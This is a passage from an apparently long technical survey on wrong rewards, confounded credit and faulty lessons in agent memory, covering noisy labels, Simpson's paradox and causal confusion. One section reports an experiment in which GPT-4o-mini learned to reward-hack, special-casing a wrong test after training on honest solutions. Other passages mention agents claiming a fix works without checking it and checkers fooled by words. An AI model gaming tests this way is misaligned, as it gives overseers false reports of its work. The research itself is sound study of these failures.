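The researchers then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a matching program compared the supposedly wrong label with that list, and GPT-5 judged the labels that still looked wrong. The researchers inspected 100 random verdicts by hand, revised GPT-5's instructions to cover its mistakes, and repeated the process with new samples until one contained no mistakes. This removed 16.4% of the labels, the figure cited earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and left 12,769 problems. If exactly 16.4%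 of the original labels were correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about 1% of the time, so a few correct labels may remain. With no errors in the last 100 verdicts, GPT-5's error rate is probably below 3%.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on the remaining wrong labels, on correct labels, and with a reward for any boxed answer. Each run made three passes over its data, or about 600 steps.

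| Test | Accuracy lost by training only on wrong labels, compared with correct ones |
|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 9.0 points |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 10.0 points |
| AMC 2023 and 2024 | 8.5 points |

Training on wrong labels worked no better than training with the boxed-answer reward, and on some tests it scored up to 5.6 points lower. After training on wrong labels, the model did slightly better than before when it had one try at each problem, but up to 6.1 points worse when it had several. This training thus made the model more likely to settle on an answer but narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

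During training, the average reward was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones. The wrong labels were the model's own common mistakes, so it could already produce them, and they were active in the sense used earlier.

Zhu and Kang also replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Training on these labels left scores 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's, although such labels should mostly have no effect. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage (+3.87 among 16 attempts), so the rare attempts that happen to match a label strongly affect training. These labels differ from Shao and colleagues' coin-toss rewards because each question kept the same number throughout and correct answers almost never earned a reward.

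Zhu and Kang call the earlier claims of robustness invalid, but their results overturn only part of what Shao and colleagues found. In both studies, training on wrong labels improved on the untrained model's single-try score, but the size of the gain differed. In the original experiment, wrong labels scored about ten points higher than the boxed-answer reward and five points lower than correct labels. With the cleaned labels, they did no better than the boxed-answer reward and scored nine points lower than correct labels. The right answers hidden among the original wrong labels are a plausible cause, but the whole difference can't be attributed to them because the learning rate, batch size and length of training also differed. In Zhu and Kang's run on wrong labels, accuracy peaked around step 200 and then declined, so stopping at 300 steps would have made the damage look smaller.

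### Five algorithms that did not close the gap

Shao and colleagues used only labels that were meant to be wrong. Real datasets mix correct and wrong labels, so Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong ones. Every share they tested lowered accuracy, and the loss grew steadily from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points at 100%.

At 50% they tried five modifications of GRPO that other researchers had proposed for more stable or less biased training:

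- Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation and a bias related to answer length.
- TIS corrects for small differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them.
- PGFC is Cai and colleagues' forward correction, here with the true error rate supplied.
- DAPO discards groups in which all rewards are equal and raises the upper clipping limit.
- SAPO makes the clipping adaptive.

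None of the methods improved on plain GRPO by more than two points across all the tests, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct labels. They also didn't solve more problems when given several tries.

The training settings make this a weaker test of some methods than it appears. Training used each batch for only one update, so token probabilities had hardly changed since sampling when the update was computed, and changes to the clipping rule had little effect. The settings also list GRPO's normalisation for every method and turn off division by the standard deviation only for Dr. GRPO. If the forward correction changed the rewards before normalisation, the normalisation cancelled that change, as explained earlier. Both points are inferences from the published settings.

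Even a correction that worked as designed would assume that every question had the same chance of being mislabeled. Here the labels were always wrong for half of the questions and always right for the other half, and an average error rate can't identify which questions were mislabeled.

### Database queries with human errors

The wrong maths labels were artificial, so Zhu and Kang repeated the comparison with mistakes that human annotators had made. They used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in ordinary language with queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The checker runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. They took 600 training examples, had one person propose corrections and another verify them, and repeated this until the two agreed. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%.

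They trained five models on the original 600 examples and on the corrected version, with ten passes over the data. The models came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta and had 32 billion to 685 billion parameters. To keep errors in the test from distorting the result, they tested the models on a version of BIRD's test set in which the company Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498 examples.

All five models did worse after training on the original examples, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. The forward correction did not help consistently. Models trained with it on the original examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained on corrected examples, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the correction was clearly worse than plain GRPO.

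This is the strongest evidence in the dispute that wrong labels matter in practice, because the errors occurred naturally, the models came from four developers, and the test had been corrected. But it covers only one task with a small training set, and the error rate is far above what most of the audits described earlier found.

### Redrawn errors and fixed errors

Several studies nevertheless report that training tolerates a good deal of error. Their results look less contradictory given the type of error and the length of training.

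| Study | Wrong rewards | Same error on every pass? | Training length | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, coding | 20% of groups flipped | no | about 33 passes | 0.6 |
| Rad and colleagues, coding | 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | no | 2 passes | 2.2 |
| Zhang, coding | tests that miss some faults | yes | 400 steps | 0.2 |
| Zhu and Kang, maths | 10% of labels wrong | yes | 3 passes | 1.5 |
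| Zhu and Kang, maths | all labels wrong | yes | 3 passes | 8.5–10.0 |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | 62% of examples faulty | yes | 10 passes | 5.7–12.1 |

Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors on each pass through the data. At a 20% error rate, about 7 of the 33 passes over any one problem pushed the model in the wrong direction and 26 in the right one, so correct rewards almost certainly outnumbered wrong ones on every problem. If the same problems had been given wrong rewards every time, about 75 of the 374 would have pushed the model the wrong way on all 33 passes, and repetition would have reinforced the errors instead of averaging them out. Zhu and Kang make a similar objection to Lv and colleagues, who reported large gains with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random. Practical checkers usually follow fixed rules, so they repeat the same errors each time.

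Zhang's result shows that consistent errors can also do little harm, as long as the tests still reward most correct programs and few wrong ones. A wrong reference answer does more harm because it makes J negative for that question.

This reconciliation is an inference from studies that differ in many ways. The coding experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and the database experiment used much larger ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has memorised part of MATH-500, which can hide damage on that benchmark. Shao and colleagues test whether a model improves on its starting point, while Zhu and Kang measure how far it falls short of a model trained on correct labels, and the same model can do both. None of these studies made a direct comparison, which would train the same model on the same tasks at the same error rate, once with errors redrawn on every pass and once with errors fixed to the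 questions.

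## Confounded outcomes: correct rewards credited to the wrong cause

The last four sections covered wrong rewards. A log whose rewards are all correct can still mislead, because it records whether an attempt succeeded but not why. A confounder such as task difficulty can make a choice look helpful when it isn't, as with the skipped trial runs in the first section.

### Two strategies and a misleading average

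Suppose an agent has two ways of working on coding tasks, A and B. Half of its tasks are easy and half are hard, and it mostly uses A on the easy ones and B on the hard ones. Its log of 200 attempts looks like this:

| Tasks | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

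B does better on both kinds of task, yet A is 33 points ahead overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because 80% of A's attempts were on easy tasks and 80% of B's were on hard ones.

The remedy is to compare the strategies on the same mix of tasks. Writing s for the strategy and d for the difficulty, the adjustment formula is

P(success | do(s)) = Σ over d of P(success | s, d) × P(d)

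Here, do(s) means that someone sets the strategy s instead of letting the agent choose it. On an even mix of tasks, A succeeds 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of the time, and B succeeds 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5% of the time. The pooled figures instead weight each success rate by P(d | s), the mix of tasks on which the agent used that strategy.

The formula gives the right answer only if d covers every factor that influenced both the choice of strategy and the result, and if the agent used each strategy at each level of difficulty. d must also exclude anything the strategy affects. If B works by making the agent run more tests, comparing only attempts with the same number of test runs would remove part of B's real advantage.

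The pooled comparison also looks far more certain than the adjusted one. A's false lead of 33 points is about five times its standard error, while B's adjusted lead of 7.5 points is only 1.3 times its standard error. A real log of this size would therefore provide weak evidence for B and apparently overwhelming evidence for A. (The rest of this example treats the success rates in the table as exact.)

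### Retries, tool failures, model versions and memory

Difficulty is the most common confounder in agent logs, but several others work the same way. Retries can produce the same reversal even when the agent never considers difficulty. Suppose the agent tries A first and switches to B only if A fails. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, A fails on 10 easy and 80 hard ones, so B gets a much harder set. If B's chances on an easy or hard task don't depend on whether A failed it, B succeeds on about 37% of these tasks, compared with 55% for A on the full set.

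Tool failures can make a fallback look bad. If an agent answers from memory only when its search tool is down, answering from memory will be associated with failure in the log, although the outage may have caused both. Similarly, if a developer introduces a planning step in the same week as a stronger model, attempts with the planning step will succeed more often whether or not planning helps. Notes in an agent's memory also confound the results when the agent retrieves them mainly for tasks similar to ones it has already solved.

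### When nobody recorded the difficulty

Without the difficulty column, the log contains only 76 successes out of 100 for A and 43 out of 100 for B. The same numbers would appear if all tasks were equally hard and A really was better. More attempts of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these two cases.

A developer might estimate difficulty afterwards, for instance from an older model's success rate on the same tasks, but adjusting for a rough estimate removes only part of the error. If the estimate misclassifies 20% of the tasks, A still comes out 22 points ahead after the adjustment.

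It works better to record the agent's probability of making each choice, known as the propensity. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, studied this approach for advertising and search systems, whose logs contain feedback only on the results they displayed. To estimate how a new policy would have performed, the method multiplies the logged feedback for each choice by the new policy's probability of making that choice and divides it by the recorded propensity.

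In the example, the agent chose A with probability 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. The estimate for always using A divides each of A's successes by its propensity and averages over all 200 attempts:

- always A: (72 ÷ 0.8 + 4 ÷ 0.2) ÷ 200 = 55%
- always B: (19 ÷ 0.2 + 24 ÷ 0.8) ÷ 200 = 62.5%

This calculation gives the same results as the adjustment formula without using the difficulty, because the propensities already record how the agent's choice depended on the task.

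With this method, a few rare choices can dominate the estimate, because a success with a propensity of 0.01 counts a hundred times. Capping the weights is a common fix, but it introduces bias. With a cap of 2, the estimates in the example become 49% for A and 34% for B, which puts the wrong strategy ahead again. Swaminathan and Joachims add a penalty for estimates with high variance, so that the learner prefers policies that the log supports well. They also point out that if the old system never made some choices, learning from its log can fail however long the log becomes. An agent that never used B on hard tasks would leave such a gap in its log.

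For language models, propensities are practical mainly for single decisions, such as which tool or prompt to use. The probability of a whole trace is the product of thousands of token probabilities, so small changes in the model produce extreme importance weights.

### What different updates do with the same log

GRPO handles the example well because it compares attempts at the same task, and those attempts usually share the same model version and stored memory too. With the success rates above and a large group, B's average advantage exceeds A's by about 0.17 on an easy task and 0.22 on a hard one, so training favours B on both. This works only if the model tries both strategies on the same task, because otherwise the group contains no comparison between them.

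Filtered fine-tuning on the pooled log keeps 119 successful traces, of which 64% use A and about three quarters come from easy tasks. The effect depends on whether the model can tell easy tasks from hard ones, because difficulty determined the choice of strategy. If it can, A's share on easy tasks barely changes, from 80% to 79%, and B's share on hard tasks rises from 80% to 86%. Both changes are in the right direction. If it can't, it learns to use A 64% of the time on all tasks. A model can lack the information to tell them apart when a developer pools traces from several models or removes part of the context in which the agent made its choice.

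Lessons drawn from logs are more vulnerable to confounding, because a summary such as "A succeeds 76% of the time and B 43%" leaves out which tasks A and B were used on. An agent that follows it will always use A, and its success rate on the even mix will fall from 59.5% to 55%. It will also stop trying B, so its later logs won't contain the evidence needed to find the mistake. A model that has only shifted towards A still tries B sometimes, and new attempts can correct it.

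### One reward for every step

Comparing whole attempts doesn't show which of their steps mattered. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a reward of zero at every step except the last. The paper identifies this as the root of the credit-assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which steps deserve credit for the result.

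Suppose an AI system makes eight attempts at the second-largest-number task. In four of them, it tests the program on a list with a repeated maximum, fixes the bug and succeeds. In the other four, it skips the test and fails. Near the end of three attempts with the test and one without, it also adds comments to the code, which have no effect on the result. Attempts with comments therefore succeed 75% of the time and attempts without them 25%, and anyone who compares the two groups will conclude that comments help.

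Under GRPO, each of the four successful attempts gets an advantage of +1, which applies to everything in the attempt. Three of them added comments after running the test and one didn't, so training pushes the model towards comments three times and away from them once. If the model normally adds comments 75% of the time after running the test, these pushes cancel, because a push is larger when the model's choice was less likely, and here the one push is as large as the other three combined. The pushes from the failed attempts cancel in the same way. If all four successful attempts had happened to contain comments, no push would have countered theirs, and training would have reinforced a useless habit.

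In GRPO with fresh attempts, ignoring clipping, useless steps therefore mainly add random variation. This variation can still be large and take many attempts to average out, because a long trace has hundreds of steps and two attempts rarely reach exactly the same point. If someone instead counts which steps appear in successful traces, useless steps are a confounder that more traces will not remove.

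Averaging also doesn't correct for a bad step that doesn't lower the reward. If an agent makes an unjustified assumption that happens to be true, a check of the final result can't penalise it. Developers can give more frequent feedback by scoring intermediate steps with a process reward model, but that model makes errors too.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

STaR's filter kept any reasoning that ended in the right answer. Gupta and Joshi note that a right answer from flawed steps is a false positive if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning. If the reward is meant only for the answer, the label is correct, and the mistake is crediting the flawed steps for that answer.

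Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four people read right answers to maths problems from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers alone. They found six recurring kinds of faulty reasoning:

| Kind of fault | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped conditions | dividing by x without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
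| Numerical coincidence | cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming a rule for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | confused working followed by the right value from nowhere | 21 |
| Unproven assumptions | treating a triangle as equilateral when the best case happens to be | 18 |
| Harmless errors | finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

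The researchers then made the model answer without any reasoning. For problems whose solutions had contained miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems whose solutions had other faults. They suggest that the model had memorised many of these answers. If so, it succeeded by recall, and training reinforced written reasoning that had little to do with that success. The test can't establish this, because the model could also have got the right answer into its top 64 by estimating well.

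Other teams have measured how common such successes are, using different definitions. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Qwen3-32B to find logically invalid steps in maths solutions that reached the right answer. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored coding agents' traces on SWE-bench Verified for repeated blind retries, missing checks and disordered work. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) looked for violations of procedure in reported successes on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks.

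| Source | Successes examined | Share with a faulty process |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | right maths answers from three models | 20–40% |
| Mang and colleagues | answers by four leading 2025 models to questions chosen to provoke faults | 14–48% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | 1,136 coding attempts that passed the tests, from eight models | 10.7% overall, 0.5–23.2% by model |
| Cao and colleagues | tasks that the benchmark scored as successes | 27–78% |

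None of these ranges is a general rate. In the first row, a judging model supplied the verdicts, and Ding and colleagues found that many such models object to trivial matters like unsimplified fractions. The second range comes from 32 questions on which every right answer from the 4-billion-parameter model had turned out to be faulty. In the coding study, a "lucky" pass is one that scores below 47 out of 100 on a formula that compares it with other passing attempts at the same task. The researchers chose this threshold because it best separated passing from failing attempts in a pilot study. A low score means the agent worked in a disorderly way, but it may have needed to do so to find the bug.

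In their training runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose during reinforcement learning, but the share of its right answers that contained invalid steps stayed at about 30%. The reward was the same with or without the invalid steps, so training put little pressure on the model to remove them. When the researchers scored these answers as failures, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended higher. They conclude that flawed solutions help a model that can't yet produce sound ones, but hold it back later.

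Their method, FAPO, therefore changes how it treats flawed answers during training. It gives right answers a reward of 1 if the reasoning is sound and 0 if it is flawed, gives wrong answers −1, and then applies GRPO's normalisation. In a group with one sound, two flawed and five wrong answers, the mean reward is −0.5, so the flawed answers get a positive advantage. With five sound, two flawed and one wrong, the mean is +0.5, so their advantage is negative.

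### A model that learned to cheat from honest solutions

The most direct test of whether correct labels can teach the wrong lesson is a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems and their test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by adding a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack.

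The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this required writing special cases for them, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and checked them with a judging model and by hand. Finally, they removed the instruction to hack from the 146 remaining examples and fine-tuned the model on them.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same type, although every solution in its training data was honest. Hacking fell when the instruction was left in the training examples. The likely cause is the reasoning preceding the solutions. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a note that one was wrong. The instruction had encouraged this reasoning, and removing the instruction left data that paired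 the reasoning with ordinary coding problems.

The same data also increased hacking in GPT-4o. It reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. In all of these models, removing the instruction from the training examples led to more hacking than keeping it.

The experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and covered one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. Commenters asked for a run that trains on the solutions without the reasoning, to show whether the reasoning is responsible. The researchers agreed this would be valuable, but the post doesn't include such a run. They also write that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They do show, for this task, that filtering on outcomes can leave a harmful pattern in the traces. A developer who generates traces with one prompt and trains with another has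 reason to check for it.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers studied the same problem in robots and simulated cars before language agents existed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive by copying a human. Its camera image includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that can't see the dashboard has to use the view of the road instead, and it drives well.

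The confounder is the driver's earlier braking, which turned on the light and usually continues into the next moment. The light and the braking are correlated in the recordings because a human was driving, but the correlation fails once the network makes the decisions.

Extra information can therefore improve a model's predictions and make its behaviour worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment in which one network saw the car's recent path and another didn't:

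| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on imitators that see their own history and learn to repeat the previous action. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), reward models trained on human preferences have a similar weakness. In three robot tasks, they learned the wrong causes of people's preferences even from many comparisons. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats causal confusion as a common problem in training neural networks.

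A language agent is exposed to the same problem because its input includes everything it has already written and done. If successful traces usually contain the sentence "the fix works" just before the agent submits, a model trained on them could learn to write that sentence and submit without checking anything. This is an analogy with the driving results, and none of these studies tested it on language agents.

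De Haan and colleagues solved the problem with interventions. They trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They ran it with different subsets hidden, recorded the total reward of each run, and used a regression to estimate which inputs helped. An alternative was to ask the expert what to do in situations where the possible policies disagreed most.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

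Recent work on language agents has also moved from reading traces to rerunning them. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* that an agent may fail at step 15 because of a decision at step 3. In their system, a language model reads each trace, separates immediate causes from root causes, and writes tips for later tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, this raised the rate of completed scenarios by up to 14.3 percentage points on held-out tasks. The gain is evidence that the tips help overall, but it is only weak evidence of how often the model identified the real cause, because a wrong diagnosis can still produce a useful tip.

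Automatic methods have done poorly at identifying what caused a failure in multi-agent systems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 such systems and had people mark the agent and step responsible. The best automatic method found the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Stronger models may do better now. The human labels are also uncertain, since *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes such annotations as costly and often ambiguous.

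*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses an experiment instead of judgement to find which step caused an outcome. It returns to one step of a recorded run, has the same model choose that step again, and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Because all later steps also run again, an early step can be blamed for variation that arises later. The method includes a rule to correct for this. It was validated on artificial cases with known causes, so its accuracy on real failures is still uncertain.

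*CausalFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest edit to a step that turns the failure into a success. Developers can then use the wrong step and its corrected version as a training pair. A success after an edit is strong evidence that the edit mattered only if unedited reruns from the same point usually fail. If 40% of those reruns succeed, one success after an edit is weak evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes a reporting standard that includes an actual rerun for claims that something earlier in a run caused a failure.

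### When a random switch settles the question

A rerun explains one trace, but to find out whether a step helps in general, a developer can let a random number decide before each attempt whether the agent performs it. Difficulty, model version and tool outages then can't influence the choice, so on average they affect attempts with and without the step equally, even if nobody recorded them. Swaminathan and Joachims note that companies usually compare a few candidate systems this way, with A/B tests.

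For strategies A and B on an even mix of easy and hard tasks, the true gap of 7.5 points is twice its standard error after about 340 attempts with each. If the developer gives both strategies equal numbers of easy and hard tasks and compares them within each kind, about 180 attempts with each are enough. Running both strategies on the same tasks reduces the variation further.

The random choice has to change only the step in question. An instruction to skip testing may also make the agent write simpler code, and the experiment would then measure both effects together. If the agent sometimes ignores the instruction, the developer should still compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, because the attempts where it disobeyed are probably unusual. Attempts also must not influence one another. If the agent saves notes from attempts with the step and reads them in attempts without it,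 the two groups will look more alike than they are. A developer can test a stored lesson the same way, by randomly including or omitting it.

Randomising a step measures its average effect for the current model on the current tasks. A step can help on hard tasks and waste time on easy ones. Two steps may help only when used together, and to detect this the developer has to switch each one on or off independently and compare all four combinations. Some steps are unsafe to skip at random, such as asking a user for confirmation before deleting files.

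Randomisation identifies what causes the reward. This matches the cause of success only if the checker is right. If adding the word "Certainly" fools the checker, randomly including or omitting it will correctly show that the word raises the reward.

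## Wrong lessons in agent memory

An agent with fixed weights learns only through what it stores in memory. A developer can read and delete a stored lesson, but can't do the same with a change to the weights. However, a wrong lesson can take full effect the first time the agent retrieves it, whereas a wrong reward in training is usually one of thousands and has only a small effect. A lesson can also be wrong even when every reward behind it was right, because the agent has to guess which features of the task made its approach work.

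### From one success to a failure on another task

Wang and colleagues use the term abstractions for the rules, summaries and skills (reusable procedures, sometimes written as code) that an agent derives from its traces. A trace is long and full of details that matter only to its own task, so a one-line rule is easier to retrieve and use. But to write the rule, the agent has to decide which details mattered.

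Suppose the agent is asked for the second-largest distinct number in the list 4, 9, 9, 7. It removes the duplicates, sorts the rest and returns 7, and the tests pass. It then stores the rule "when a task involves a list of numbers, remove duplicates first". Removing them was right here because the task asked for distinct numbers. The agent can't tell from one success whether the same step is right for every list of numbers, but it stored the broader rule anyway.

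Later the agent has to write a function that returns the median. A typical memory system converts the text of each task into a series of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the entries whose embeddings are closest to the new task's. Both tasks involve sorting a list, so the system retrieves the rule. The agent removes the duplicates from 4, 9, 9, 7 and returns 7, but the median of the full list is 8, so the attempt correctly gets a reward of 0.

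This failure may not reveal that the rule is wrong, because the agent still succeeds at most tasks where it follows the rule. Finding the largest number in a list, or checking whether the list contains a 7, gives the same result with or without duplicates.

Wang and colleagues measured the immediate effect of correct and incorrect skills on 30 tasks from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills with the same intended scope, one containing a correct procedure and the other an incorrect one. Qwen3-Coder-Next completed 23% of the tasks without skills, 40% with the correct skills and 20% with the incorrect ones. The three-point drop with incorrect skills is about one task, so the test is better evidence that correct skills help than that incorrect ones harm.

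### How a deleted lesson can return

Suppose a developer sees the failed median task and deletes the rule. The store still contains the ten traces the agent produced while following it. All ten begin by removing duplicates, and nine succeeded because duplicates made no difference. When the agent next looks for patterns in its successes, it finds nine that share a first step and may write the same rule again.

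A faulty rule in an agent's memory shapes new traces, and the agent derives the same fault from those traces, even after a developer deletes the rule. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. The agent may also have already derived other rules from the traces, and these stay in memory when the developer deletes the first one.

Raw traces can also pass on errors, since an agent may copy a bad step from a trace it retrieves. Wang and colleagues cite *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a study of "experience-following", among earlier work on how repeated use of generated content biases later behaviour. In error reproduction, the mistake also becomes a general rule, which the agent may apply to tasks that the old traces would not have matched.

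The paper breaks one round of this process into three probabilities:

chance of storing a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that a new rule draws on at least one trace that the agent produced with a faulty rule in its input, α is the chance that such a new rule is itself faulty, and η is the chance that the agent then stores the faulty new rule. With made-up values of 50%, 40% and 80%, the product is 16%. A developer can reduce any of the three, for example by lowering q by leaving affected traces out of the summary, or lowering η by checking new rules before storage. The formula covers a single round and doesn't imply that errors must accumulate.

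The evidence that harmful rules lead to more harmful rules in practice is only correlational. Wang and colleagues flagged a stored rule as harmful if the agent succeeded at least five percentage points less often on held-out tasks where it retrieved the rule than on those where it didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were flagged more often than other rules. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

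A confounder could produce the same pattern. If two rules concern a hard type of task, the agent retrieves them mainly on hard tasks, and both get flagged even if neither contains a mistake. The researchers acknowledge this problem. They give no group sizes or method for estimating uncertainty, and they did not recheck the totals against the underlying logs. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how much of the harm from stored rules comes from it.

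### Why pruning can keep the wrong rules

Many systems try to control bad lessons by deleting entries that perform poorly. Wang and colleagues tested a version of one such system, AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that have been in use for a while. The score is

score = success rate of tasks that used the skill × ln(1 + number of uses)

The second factor keeps the system from trusting a skill after one or two lucky uses, but it also favours rules that are too general. Suppose the agent has used the duplicates rule 40 times with a success rate of 63%, and a narrow, reliable rule three times with three successes. The duplicates rule scores 2.3 and the narrow rule scores 1.4, so pruning would remove the narrow rule first, even though it is more reliable.

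In six comparisons on two models, AutoRefine beat a memory of unpruned abstractions once, matched it once and did worse four times. Pruning may not explain these results, because AutoRefine also writes and retrieves its skills differently. A better scoring rule might also give better results.

### Keeping the traces and discarding the guidance

Wang and colleagues propose a design that never stores abstractions. Their system, Anti-Persistence, keeps every trace and outcome. Before a new task it retrieves traces of similar tasks and handles them in one of four ways:

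- It gives the traces to the agent as they are.
- It extracts patterns of action from successful traces.
- It writes a plan based on successful traces.
- It writes warnings based on failed traces, with one successful trace for contrast if there is one.

The last three need an extra call to the language model. The agent uses the resulting guidance for the current task, then the system deletes the guidance and stores only the new trace and outcome. For the median task, the system could reread the trace from the second-largest-number task and notice that the word "distinct" doesn't apply this time.

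To choose among the four options, the system compares the average reward each earned on up to ten similar past tasks. It adds a bonus for options it has rarely tried and subtracts 0.05 for an extra call. Comparing similar tasks reduces confounding by task difficulty, though the researchers note that some confounding remains.

The design prevents only the direct reuse of a wrong rule. Bad temporary guidance still affects the trace, which stays in memory, and the system may later derive the same mistake from it.

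### Results on held-out tasks

The researchers tested the design on three text-based benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. The researchers froze its memory before testing the agent on other tasks. The table gives success rates after the last round, averaged over three runs. Reflexion is the earlier design that stores written reflections.

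| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion | Traces | Abstractions | Both | Traces and temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
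| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 52.9% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

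Temporary guidance gave the best result in seven of the nine settings. The two exceptions were both with Gemma: Reflexion did slightly better on ALFWorld, by about one task out of 134, and storing both traces and abstractions did better on ScienceWorld. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Temporary guidance's one-point lead over plain traces with Llama on WebShop is just as small.

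On average, stored abstractions helped compared with no memory, but less than traces did. Adding abstractions to traces lowered success in seven of the nine settings. For Llama on ScienceWorld, the combination did worse than no memory.

A separate experiment isolates the effect of storage more clearly. The system generated guidance in both versions but stored it for later tasks in only one.

| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
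|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

This is the best evidence in the paper for discarding derived guidance, particularly with the weaker model. It doesn't show why storing the guidance did harm. The agent may have reused faulty guidance directly, repeated the same faults when deriving new guidance, or had less room in its input for useful traces.

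The advantage also depends on the settings. The researchers tried eight alternatives to their defaults on Qwen3-Coder-Next, changing how many traces the system retrieves, how many past outcomes it consults and how quickly it discounts old ones. All eight still beat plain traces on ALFWorld, but none did on WebShop, where they scored 44.7% to 50.0% against 50.7% for plain traces. One of the eight, which retrieves a single trace instead of the default five, scored ten points lower than the default on ALFWorld and eight points lower on WebShop. This fits the idea that one past attempt is a weak basis for advice.

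### Testing a lesson before storing it

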